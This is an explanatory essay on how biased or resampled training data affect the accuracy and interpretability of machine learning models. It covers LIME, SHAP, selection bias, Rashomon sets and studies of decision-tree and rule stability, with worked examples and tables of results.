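# Accuracy and interpretability under biased training data, and when to trust an explanation

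## What accuracy measures and what an explanation needs

Machine learning builds predictive models from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. An induction algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes and returns a model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, that predicts the outcome of a new case. The model's decision logic is the features, rules or weights that lead from input to prediction, and interpretability is how far a person can follow that logic. Doctors, loan officers and regulators often need interpretability as much as correct predictions, because they have to justify a decision, contest it or notice that it is based on something absurd.

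Training data are seldom a fair sample of the cases a model will be used on, and they change over time. Suppose a hospital retrains its model on new records and the model's score stays the same. The explanation that staff gave for the old predictions may no longer hold, even though one might expect a model that had lost the real pattern to predict worse.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested that guess on 25 public tabular datasets. They split each dataset at random into training and test parts 100 times, retrained a range of models on the splits and compared the resulting rankings of important features. The rankings varied more than the predictions did, and higher accuracy was not associated with more stable rankings. This lack of association may be partly because the methods scored about equally well on most datasets, which left little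 variation in accuracy to compare with stability. Still, methods with similar accuracy differed in stability, which should concern anyone who judges a model by its accuracy alone.

### What the scores count

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It misleads when one outcome is rare. If 4% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 96% accurate. The same model has an F1 score of zero, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

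All of these measures compare a model's outputs with outcomes. Two models with the same outputs get the same score, even if their internal logic differs. The scores also depend on where the test cases come from. Analysts usually test on a held-back part of the data they collected, so any distortion in how the data was collected is also present in the test.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

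Some models need no separate explanation. *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2018) counts decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models as readable. A path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, and a linear model's coefficients give the direction and size of each feature's contribution. These models are readable only when they are small, since a linear model with a thousand active features is no easier to understand than a neural network.

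For large models, people use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. One option is a surrogate model, a simple model that an analyst trains to imitate the complex one and then interprets in its place. Another is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a surrogate model around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model with a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original case. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, which describes the original model's behaviour near that case and may be wrong elsewhere.

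*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders to get each feature's credit. The credits add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit is its weight times its value minus its mean, that is, weight × (value − mean). For example, if such a model computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and every feature averages zero, then a case in which all three features equal 1 has credits of 1, 2 and 3.

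### Stability, fidelity and validity

An explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another, and much confusion about biased data comes from running the respects together.

Here, stability always means how little an explanation, or a model's structure, changes when the training data or the learning procedure changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) instead reserves the word for explanations that vary slowly between neighbouring inputs of one fixed model, and treats sensitivity to changes in the model or the data as a matter of robustness. For trees compared after retraining, *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) distinguishes semantic stability, the degree to which two trees make the same predictions, from the structural stability that a reader of the tree depends on, which is the degree to which they have the same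 form.

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes the model it explains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that fidelity differs from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the output. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treated LIME explanations of positive decisions as rules and measured how often a case that fitted the explanation got a negative decision from the model. This false positive rate was 19.8% on one credit dataset, 15.7% on another and 3.3% on a third. An applicant who was refused and then changed their file to match the explanation would sometimes have been refused again.

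Validity is whether the relationship in the explanation holds in the world, not just in the model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful and apparently right about the classifier, but worthless as an account of how atheists write.

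Fidelity and validity can conflict within a single method. SHAP must fill in values for features it has not yet revealed, either by drawing them from the whole population, which ignores correlations, or by inferring them from the features already known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two approaches on a linear model of five-year mortality that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Ignoring correlations gave body mass index no credit, which is correct about the model. Using correlations gave it some, because it correlates with waist circumference. They call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected borrower needs to know what the bank's model uses, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug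 response cares little about one particular model. In their simulation of the biologist's problem, with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the approach that used correlations recovered more of the causal genes.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that high accuracy and high fidelity together cannot establish validity. Two models can agree with a phenomenon everywhere but have different internal structures. Both are then perfectly accurate, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations, yet at most one has the right structure. No way of weighting accuracy and fidelity will identify it. The missing information has to come from training data curated to break a known confound, an architecture that can represent only the intended kind of mechanism, or independent theory. The argument seems right, and it applies even more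 strongly to ordinary models, which are not perfectly accurate, so even more alternative models can match their accuracy.

### How training data mislead

The mildest problem is random sampling variation, which means that any finite sample differs a little from its population by chance. Selection bias occurs when cases have unequal chances of entering the sample. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) distinguishes the two because drawing more cases tends to eliminate sampling variation but does nothing about selection bias.

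The usual notation gives each case a selection variable s, which is 1 if the case is in the training data and 0 otherwise. With x for the inputs and y for the outcome, selection bias means that P(s=1|x,y) differs from case to case. In medical data the causes can be social, and *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) gives income, education and disability status as examples of variables that determine who is in the sample. Selection can also create an association between traits that are independent in the population. If both traits influence whether a person is recorded, they will generally be associated among the people recorded. A model will use that association, and a faithful explanation of the model will show it.

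If the selection probabilities are known, an analyst can correct for the selection bias. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) shows that weighting each training case by P(s=1)/P(s=1|x,y) makes the expected training error equal to the error on the full population, as long as every kind of case had some chance of selection. A large pool of unlabelled records is enough to estimate the weights if selection depends on the inputs alone, but not if it also depends on the outcome.

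Selection on inputs alone closely resembles covariate shift, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a lender may get more young applicants, who repay at the same rate as young applicants did before. In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, as when a spending pattern that used to be innocent becomes a sign of fraud. Ozechi (2026) argues in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* that an explanation should change under concept drift, because what it describes has changed. Covariate shift gives no such reason, since P(y|x) is unchanged, although a model may still come to rely on different features.

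Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than the other in the training data. This may accurately reflect the population, but it leaves few examples of the rare outcome, so chance can strongly affect results for that outcome even when the dataset is large. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup headers. Shortcuts are hard to detect by scoring a model on held-out data from the same source, because those data contain them too.

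### What the learning objective leaves out

Most induction algorithms that aim for readable models minimise, exactly or roughly, a sum of the form

L(f) + λΩ(f)

where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, Ω(f) is a measure of its complexity, and λ sets how much extra loss is worth accepting for a simpler model. For decision trees, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the share of misclassified cases for L and the number of leaves for Ω. With λ = 0.01, each additional leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to pay for itself.

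The penalty is meant partly to keep the model readable and partly to stop the algorithm from memorising noise. It rewards small models, but a small model may not be true or match the one from the previous training run, because the sum of training loss and penalty has no term for the previous tree or for the mechanism that produced the outcomes. If two trees have the same number of leaves, their penalties are equal and the algorithm prefers the one with the lower training loss, even if the difference is a single case.

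Near-ties of this kind are common. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. Arslan's group notes that this set may contain more than 10¹² trees, even with only ten features and a tree depth of four. Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute instability to the many models that have similar predictive power but very different structures, because a slight change in the data can change which one is optimal.

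Favoring simpler models can make explanations less stable. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) contains a theorem that an algorithm that encourages sparsity, meaning models that use few features, cannot be stable. This is a worst-case result, and sparse models may be stable enough on a given dataset. Intuitively, when several correlated features carry the same information, a sparse method keeps one and drops the others, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps.

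Post hoc methods have the same problem. LIME minimises the sum of infidelity and complexity, so it also returns a simple description that fits well but is not guaranteed to be the only one. And if the underlying model's logic has changed, a faithful explanation has to change too. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem to training on labels alone, which does not constrain a model's decision function enough. In its experiments, ten models trained on the same data with only labels needed a large dataset before their predictions became consistent with one another. Models that were also given reasons during training made consistent predictions at every dataset size.

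An algorithm can find more stable trees if it is designed to look for them. Bertsimas and Digalakis did this on six medical problems by measuring the structural distance between trees. On average, stability rose by 38% and predictive power fell by 4.6%. That trade-off is reasonable in many clinics, but an algorithm that considers only loss and size can't make it.

### Two features and one split

In a small example, features A and B each predict a yes/no outcome, and the algorithm can build only a tree with one split, so it must use one feature or the other. In the population, both features are right in 63.2% of cases, only A is right in 16.8%, only B in 15.8%, and neither in 4.2%. A tree that splits on A is therefore 80% accurate and one that splits on B is 79% accurate, so the best tree uses A.

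In a random sample of 1,000 cases, about 168 favour A and about 158 favour B. The rest do not help to choose between them, because both features are right or both are wrong. A's expected lead is 10 cases, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 18, so B is chosen in roughly 29% of samples if a coin toss settles ties. This happens by chance, without anyone making a mistake, and it lowers accuracy by one percentage point. With 10,000 cases, B would be chosen only about 4% of the time, because larger samples reduce the effect of random variation.

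Suppose instead that the collection process loses half of the cases where only A is right. In the notation above, P(s=1|x,y) is 0.5 for those cases and 1 for all others. The sample then represents 91.6% of the population. A is right in 78.2% of the sample (71.6 of 91.6 points) and B in 86.2% (79.0 of 91.6). The tree switches to B, and more data collected the same way will make the switch more certain.

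An analyst who tests on held-out cases from the same collection sees accuracy rise from 80% to 86.2%, but on the full population it falls from 80% to 79%. The explanation also changes completely. Everyone whom staff told "this is because of A" would now be told "this is because of B", and the true-to-the-model version of SHAP would move all the credit from A to B. The new tree is perfectly readable and is a perfectly faithful description of itself, and B does predict the outcome. But a reader would naturally and wrongly conclude that B is the better predictor.

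The two trees differ in accuracy by one point, but they give different answers for 32.6% of the population. These are the people for whom exactly one feature is right.

Counting each remaining case of the underrepresented kind twice would restore A's lead. But the analyst would have to know that cases of that kind were missing, and cannot learn this from the sample alone because the loss depends on the outcome as well as the inputs.

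### Comparing rates of decline

It is tempting to sum up such results by asking whether accuracy or interpretability falls faster under bias. The question has an answer only under certain conditions. The researcher must apply the same bias to both, in increasing doses, and measure both at every dose. Two measurements, before and after, give a difference and not a rate. In the example the dose is the share of only-A cases that the collection loses:

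| Only-A cases lost | A's accuracy in the sample | B's accuracy in the sample | Feature the tree uses | Tree's accuracy on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 79.0% | A | 80% |
| 5% | 79.8% | 79.7% | A | 80% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 80.3% | B | 79% |
| 25% | 79.1% | 82.5% | B | 79% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 86.2% | B | 79% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 95.0% | B | 79% |

These figures assume a sample so large that chance doesn't affect them. The switch happens at a dose of about 6%. Neither the explanation nor the true accuracy changes again at higher doses, so a study that compared only 10% with 50% would show no change in either.

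Even with no bias, two independent samples of 1,000 cases lead to different features about 41% of the time. If a researcher retrains once on biased data, gets a different tree and blames the bias, the difference will often be due to chance.

The size of a decline also depends on how it is measured. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 79% is a fall of 1.25%, but it is also a 5% rise in errors, from 20% to 21%. The same is true of the explanation's decline. The overlap between the features of the old and new trees has dropped by 100%, while the agreement between their predictions has dropped by about 33%. Any of these numbers is defensible, but a 10% fall on one measure is not equivalent to a 10% fall on another.

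The same difficulty arises in real studies. Ozechi followed a fraud detector through four successive periods of payment data. F1 fell by 24% and the area under the precision-recall curve by 46%. Fidelity, measured by how far the detector's output moved when typical values replaced the five highest-ranked features, fell by 9.1%. Performance therefore fell about two and a half times or about five times as fast as fidelity, depending on the performance metric, and neither ratio means much. The drift also did not increase steadily across the periods. The share of features whose distribution had shifted rose from 54% to 70%, fell to 61%, then rose to 65%.

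The ranking of models by the stability of their explanations can depend on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three neural networks to classify chest X-rays, all with an AUC above 0.99. They then measured how much the heat maps that mark influential image regions overlapped between an earlier and a later stage of training, where 1 would mean identical regions. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, at 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scored higher than InceptionV3, at 0.690 against 0.643. The criteria researchers use for fidelity also produce conflicting rankings of explanations, which is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

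Researchers can instead compare doses, which puts the results for accuracy and explanation in the same unit. They decide in advance what counts as a failure of each, such as a loss of two points of accuracy on the full population or a change in the feature at the root of the tree, and report the dose at which each failure occurs. By these standards, the explanation in the two-feature example fails once the collection has lost about 6% of the cases where only A is right, while accuracy does not fail at any dose.

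## Trees, rules and linear models retrained on changed samples

A full decision tree can have a near-tie between candidate splits at every node, while a tree with a single split has only one. In 2018 Guidotti and Ruggieri studied how much readable models change when their training sample changes, to find out whether interpretability survives selection bias.

They took ten public datasets from the UCI repository, a standard source of test problems for machine learning. The datasets had 208 to 581,012 cases, 14 to 166 features and 2 to 19 classes. On each they trained three kinds of readable model: decision trees (CART and C4.5), sets of if-then rules (FOIL and CPAR) and linear models (LASSO and RIDGE). LASSO and RIDGE both penalise large coefficients, but LASSO sets many of them to exactly zero, while RIDGE shrinks them and almost never removes one.

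They varied the sample using cross-validation. They divided the data at random into ten folds with the same mix of classes, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, until each fold had been used for testing. Repeating this five times gave 50 models for each combination of dataset, algorithm and way of preparing the training folds. They trained some models on unaltered folds, some after feature selection and the rest after instance selection. One feature selection method repeatedly discarded the weakest feature until half were left, and two others kept only the features with the strongest statistical link to the class. The instance selection methods evened out the classes. Random undersampling discards cases of the common class, random oversampling duplicates cases of the rare class, and SMOTE creates new rare cases part-way between a real case and one of its neighbours. They left the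 test folds unaltered.

### Comparing two models

Guidotti and Ruggieri used two kinds of measure. Structural measures describe a single model by its number of features, its number of nodes or the length of its rules. An algorithm is stable on a structural measure if its 50 models have similar values. Comparative measures describe how similar two models are, and the researchers averaged them over all pairs of the 50 models.

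Suppose a bank has five features on file: age, income, debt, savings and region. Its old tree splits on age, income and debt, and its new tree on age, income and savings. Both trees use three features, so the number of features, a structural measure, doesn't change. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of features both trees use divided by the number that at least one uses, here 2/4 = 0.5. The Pearson correlation is computed from rows that mark each feature with a one if the tree uses it and a zero if not. Here the rows are (1,1,1,0,0) and (1,1,0,1,0), and their correlation is 0.17. If the bank had 20 features on file, the same two trees would correlate at 0.61, because the correlation also counts features that neither tree uses as agreement.

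A linear model also gives its features an order of importance, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Kendall's τ measures how closely two such orders agree. It is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. If one model's order is income, debt, age, savings and the next model's is income, age, debt, savings, five of the six pairs keep their order and τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

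All of these measures ignore thresholds. If one tree rejects everyone with an income below 20,000 and another rejects everyone with an income below 60,000, they count as identical because they use the same feature.

### What the fifty models showed

Trees and rules had the best F1 scores and linear models the worst. The order was roughly reversed for the stability of feature sets, with linear models first and decision trees and models trained on rebalanced data last. Guidotti and Ruggieri concluded that an analyst has to trade off accuracy against stability.

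Data preparation also affected how consistent the models were. On a census dataset of 299,285 cases, feature selection made the rule models stable. Instance selection made the feature sets of trees and rules more erratic, and more models differed sharply from the rest. It also did not improve the F1 rankings, so on these data rebalancing the classes tended to make explanations less consistent without improving predictions.

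More stable models overfitted less, with overfitting measured as the drop in F1 from the training folds to the test fold, relative to the training score. This makes sense because an algorithm that fits the noise in one sample will fit different noise in the next. Although unstable models overfitted more, trees still predicted better than linear models on the test folds, which complicates the supposed trade-off.

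Larger trees varied more in size than small ones, partly because a standard deviation tends to grow with the mean. Among linear models, LASSO's feature rankings were generally more stable than RIDGE's. RIDGE therefore looked stable in which features it used, but less so in how it ranked their importance.

Guidotti and Ruggieri found no generally valid pattern beyond these relations. They recommended that analysts carry out a stability impact assessment as well as testing accuracy. The analyst retrains the model many times while varying the data collection, features, cases and algorithm, then reports the spread of the interpretability measures. The proposal is sound, even though the experiment provides less evidence about selection bias than its opening question suggested.

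### How little the samples were biased

Two training sets from the same round of ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their cases. Every case has the same 90% chance of being in a given training set, so P(s=1|x,y), in the notation of the previous section, is constant. There is therefore no selection bias, and the training sets differ only by chance.

Rebalancing is formally a mild kind of selection bias, because it makes the chance of selection depend on the outcome. Under- and oversampling pick at random within each class, so they change how common an outcome is but not what the cases with that outcome look like. Hospital records that cover mainly insured patients would probably distort both.

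A larger gap is that Guidotti and Ruggieri compared the 50 rebalanced models only with one another, not with the 50 models from untouched data. If a bias drove all 50 to the same wrong feature, the feature sets would match perfectly and the algorithm would count as stable. In the two-feature example, two unbiased samples of 1,000 cases lead to the same feature about 59% of the time. If data collection misses half of the cases where only A is right, two samples lead to the same feature, B, practically every time, so the bias improves the explanation by this measure.

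The conference version, *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2019), describes the experiment as a study of stability under feature, instance and model selection, which fits the design better than the original question about selection bias.

Sample size is another confounder, and researchers had known about it for two decades. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) reported experiments on 19 datasets with five methods of pruning (cutting back branches that seem to fit noise). Oates and Jensen grew C4.5 trees on 5% of the training data, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. With the default pruning, accuracy levelled off before all the data was used on 16 of the 19 datasets, but the trees kept growing on all 16. Trees from the smaller samples were on average 38% smaller and less than 0.2 percentage points less accurate.

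Jensen, Oates and Cohen (1997), in *Building simple models*, traced the excess growth to the number of subtrees that an algorithm compares. The best of many candidates will look good partly by luck, and the algorithms did not correct for this. When the researchers did, little or no excess structure remained.

Undersampling shrinks the training set and oversampling enlarges it, so some of the changes that followed rebalancing may come from the number of cases rather than the mix of classes. The remedy from 1997 was to remove the same number of cases at random as a baseline and see how much of the change remains. A stability impact assessment for selection bias could use this baseline. The analyst would remove increasing numbers of a chosen kind of case, separately remove equal numbers at random, and compare each resulting model with the one trained on the full data.

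Some of the gap between trees and linear models also comes from settings. The researchers mostly kept the default parameters, which set no limit on the depth of a CART tree, so a leaf can hold a single case. Such a tree is about as unstable as a tree can be, and few people would show it to a doctor. The linear models had to predict the class as an integer, which imposes an arbitrary order on the 19 classes and probably lowered their F1.

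RIDGE ranks first for stability almost automatically, because it keeps nearly every feature each time. If two models use every feature, both rows contain only ones and their Pearson correlation is undefined, so the score depends on a convention. LASSO's result is more informative because LASSO selects a subset of features, although its selection can vary a good deal when features are correlated.

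The 2018 experiment shows that the list of features in an ordinary tree may change when about a tenth of the data changes, even if the tree has a good F1 score. The experiment did not test how the same models behave when a whole kind of case is missing from the data.

### From a near-tie to a different tree

CART and C4.5 are greedy algorithms, which means they choose the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would lead to a better tree later. CART picks the split that most reduces the average Gini impurity. In a group where a share p of cases has the outcome, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all or none of the cases have the outcome and 0.5 when half do.

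Suppose a tree is trained on 100 borrowers, half of whom defaulted, so the impurity starts at 0.5. A split on income puts 40 defaulters among the 50 borrowers with low incomes and 10 among the 50 with high incomes, which reduces the impurity by 0.180. A split on debt puts 39 defaulters among the 50 with high debts and 11 among the others, which reduces it by 0.157. The tree splits on income at the root because that reduces the impurity more.

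The next sample is the same but without three borrowers, all defaulters with low incomes and low debts. The split on income had classified them correctly, while the split on debt had not. Without them, a split on income lowers the impurity by 0.172 and a split on debt lowers it by 0.186, so the tree now splits on debt at the root.

The first run then looks for its second split among people with low incomes, and the second run looks among people with high debts, so the best feature or threshold may differ. Because the algorithm never revisits an earlier choice, later evidence for income cannot restore it to the root. The groups also shrink at every level, from 100 cases to about 50 and then 25, and in smaller groups even fewer changed cases can reverse a near-tie.

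*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites an observation by Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, that randomly removing only 2% to 3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree. In the example, three cases in 100 were enough to produce a different tree, and a single split on debt classifies about as well as a single split on income.

### Different trees with the same predictions

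A decision tree can change without changing the rule it represents. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with a steady job and no arrears. One tree can test for the job first and another for arrears first, and both will approve the same people.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, worked through this case for two independent yes/no features, each true half the time. Gini importance, a common score that adds up the impurity each feature removes, gave the second feature in the tree twice the importance of the one at the root. In the equivalent tree with the features in the opposite order, the scores were reversed. A report based on these scores would give a different main reason for the same decisions. SHAP and LIME avoid this error because they use only a model's outputs.

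To see how common such duplicates are, the researchers listed all trees up to three levels deep that scored within 0.02 of the best on four datasets. The score was the error rate plus 0.01 per leaf. They then rewrote each tree as a minimal logical formula, which is the same for all trees that make the same predictions.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees with distinct logic |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
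| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Between 80% and 92% of the near-optimal trees duplicated the logic of others. That still leaves 55 distinct rules on the easiest dataset and thousands on the hardest, so the instability of trees is not just the same logic written in different ways. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check whether any two trees have the same logic, by comparing each path of one with each path of the other. If some case could satisfy the conditions of two paths that end in different predictions, the trees differ on that case.

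*Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (Turney, 1995) raised the concern about notation before these tools existed. Turney had used decision trees to help engineers find the causes of low yield in a factory. The engineers had good reason to think that the causes were fairly constant, and they lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even when Turney could show that the trees were accurate. He considered measuring stability by counting the features that two trees share, but rejected this partly because it treats logically equivalent trees as different.

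Turney's alternative was agreement, the probability that two classifiers give the same answer to a randomly drawn case. He trained them on separate halves of the data, a harsher test than ten-fold cross-validation. He also preferred to draw the comparison cases uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values, including ones that never occur in practice. Suppose two yes/no sensors match in 98% of real cases, and one tree uses the first sensor while the other uses the second. The trees agree on 98% of real cases but on only half of the uniformly drawn ones, where the sensors are uncorrelated, so the uniform draw reveals that the trees use different logic.

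Which version to use depends on what the reader needs. A bank that wants to know how many customers a new tree will affect should compare predictions on real customers. The factory engineers wanted to know what to adjust, so it mattered which sensor the tree used, since adjusting one machine could break the correlation. Turney also pointed out that an algorithm with a constant output is perfectly stable, so a stability measure means little without an accuracy measure.

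### Searching for trees and rules that stay the same

Bertsimas and Digalakis used hospital data to search directly for stable trees. Their measure treats a tree as a set of paths. Each path has a range of allowed values for every feature and a predicted class, and two paths are close if their ranges overlap and their classes match. The distance between two trees is the total distance under the best pairing of their paths, plus a penalty for each unpaired path. The order of the tests along a path does not matter, so the approval paths of the two lending trees above match exactly. The distance between the trees is still above zero because they divide the refused applicants differently.

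In the first round of the search, the researchers train many trees on resampled versions of an early part of the data, with different limits on depth and leaf size. In the second round, they do the same with all the data. For each second-round tree they compute its average distance from the first-round trees and its AUC on held-out patients, and they discard the tree if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. On average five trees remained, and a hospital can choose among them.

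They illustrated the benefit with data from 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of tumour. When they doubled the training data, the usual method's tree shrank from four levels and five features to two levels and two features. The distance between the two trees was 11.21% of the maximum possible. That is large on this scale, since moving a tree's thresholds by half their range on average produces a distance of only about 12.5%. With the stable method, the features stayed the same, one threshold moved slightly, and the distance was 0.18%.

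The average gain of 38% in stability for a loss of 4.6% in AUC comes from comparing the most stable of the surviving trees (AUC 0.763) with the most accurate (AUC 0.80). The most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a tree from ordinary cross-validation in three of the six hospital problems. A hospital that now uses ordinary cross-validation may therefore gain stability without losing AUC. But the second round of data came from the same source as the first. If that source left out a kind of patient, the trees in both rounds would share the error, and the search would favour a tree typical of them.

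SIRUS produces a stable list of rules by keeping those that appear often in a random forest. The forest contains many trees, each trained on a random part of the data with a random choice of features, and splits are allowed only at about ten fixed points per feature. Every node in the forest becomes a candidate rule. SIRUS keeps the rules that appear in more than a set share of the trees, removes redundant ones and averages the rest. A rule that depends on a chance split in one tree rarely reaches the threshold. Bénard and colleagues, who developed the method, proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that two independent samples from the same population produce the same list of rules approaches 1 as the samples grow.

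They tested SIRUS on 19 UCI datasets and borrowed the idea of comparing all pairs of cross-validation models from Guidotti and Ruggieri. Stability here is the share of rules that two models have in common, and error is 1 − AUC. Five of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Rules, CART / SIRUS | Stability, CART / SIRUS | Error, CART / SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Statlog | 10 / 16 | 0.30 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
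| Diabetes | 13 / 8 | 0.29 / 0.81 | 0.25 / 0.19 |
| Credit German | 18 / 20 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.29 / 0.25 |
| Haberman | 2 / 5 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| Vote | 2 / 7 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.06 / 0.02 |

Across all 19 datasets, SIRUS had an average stability of 0.73 and an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.51 and 0.19 for CART. One method can therefore be both more stable and more accurate than another, and the trade-off reported in 2018 looks like a property of the algorithms compared there rather than a general rule.

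CART was the more stable method on four datasets, for different reasons. On Haberman it produced about two rules and predicted barely better than chance, which is close to Turney's constant output. On Vote its two rules were accurate, presumably because one feature is so informative that no other comes close to being chosen for the root.

Counting rules understates how hard SIRUS is to read. A tree explains each decision with one path, but every SIRUS rule contributes to every prediction, so a reader has to average seven survival rates to get the prediction for a single Titanic passenger. The stability scores also depend on the fixed split points that Bénard and his co-authors imposed on all methods for this comparison. Without these split points, two trees from independent samples would almost never share an exact threshold on a continuous feature, and CART's score would be zero.

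More recent methods also try to derive a single readable model from a forest. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) studied artificial representative trees, which are single trees built to resemble a whole random forest. Over 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, these trees used almost the same features every time, while the features in ordinary decision trees varied much more. Predictions were about equally stable for both, with ordinary trees very slightly ahead, so the only advantage of the representative trees was that they showed readers a more consistent set of features.

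*COMNETS* (2025) reports that an oblique tree kept its shape when trained on 50%, 75% and 100% of a dataset about wireless networks. Such a tree splits on weighted sums of features instead of on one feature at a time, and its weights shifted only slightly. This is only one case, and the training method, TAO, starts from a tree of a given shape and adjusts the weights within it, which partly explains why the shape stayed the same.

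Averaging many models is the older way to reduce instability, but it means giving up the single tree. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested it in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, mainly on verbal autopsies, in which a model infers a cause of death from an interview with relatives. Training on many random subsets and averaging the results steadied the predictions of unstable classifiers. When classifiers were already stable, the random choice of subsets added noise to the predictions, which faded only slowly as the number of subsets grew.

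Edelhertz and colleagues also averaged over the Rashomon set, which worked only if the models in it made different predictions. If two features carry exactly the same information, a model based on one makes the same predictions as a model based on the other, so averaging them changes nothing. A reader would still see two different explanations.

For the person whom a decision concerns, an average over the whole dataset may hide a lot. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) defines structural regret for a single case x as the variance of its predicted probability across trees grown on different random samples:

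R(x) = Var(p̂(x; T))

Here T is the random tree and p̂ is the probability it assigns. An analyst can estimate R(x) by retraining on resampled data and tracking how one person's prediction changes. Structural regret shrinks to zero with more data if the tree's structure stabilizes, which is not guaranteed. A low value means only that the prediction is steady, since trees with different logic can give the same person the same probability.

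### Updating a model instead of replacing it

Turney listed three ways to make a learning algorithm more stable: more data, a stronger built-in preference for certain models, and a memory of the model it last produced. Car insurers, who retrain their pricing models often because policies are short, now have evidence on the third method.

Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, retrained four types of model on three public datasets of 100,021 to 183,999 policyholders. Three are additive, which means they add up one curve per feature, and sometimes surfaces for pairs of features, then apply a final transformation to get the prediction. The generalised linear model (GLM) uses a straight line for each numerical feature, the generalised additive model (GAM) uses smooth curves, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses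 step-shaped curves built from many small trees. The fourth, XGBoost, is a large collection of trees that nobody can read directly.

For an additive model a reader can see each feature's curve before and after an update. Côté and Côté measured the change as

MSS = Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ [fⱼ,new(xᵢ) − fⱼ,old(xᵢ)]²

where j runs over the curves and surfaces and i over the n policyholders. A term that only one of the two models uses counts as zero in the other. The sum separates by feature, so an insurer can see which part of the explanation moved.

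On a Belgian dataset of 163,212 policyholders, the GLM had the most stable structure and predictions but was on average the least accurate. The EBM was about as accurate as XGBoost, and its structure was more stable than the GAM's. In the claim frequency models, much of the change involved old vehicles, which were rare in the data. The EBM also changed because it used different pairs of features before and after the update. A large change in structure did not always alter a customer's price, since shifts in different curves could cancel out.

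The researchers then tried sequential modelling, in which the new model starts from the old model's predictions and learns only the corrections. This roughly halved the change in the EBM's structure in eight of nine tests. The average relative change in predictions fell by 30% to 88% for the EBM and XGBoost, and predictive error changed by less than 1% in most cases. Keeping the old model's tuning settings, a simpler step, also helped the EBM in most tests.

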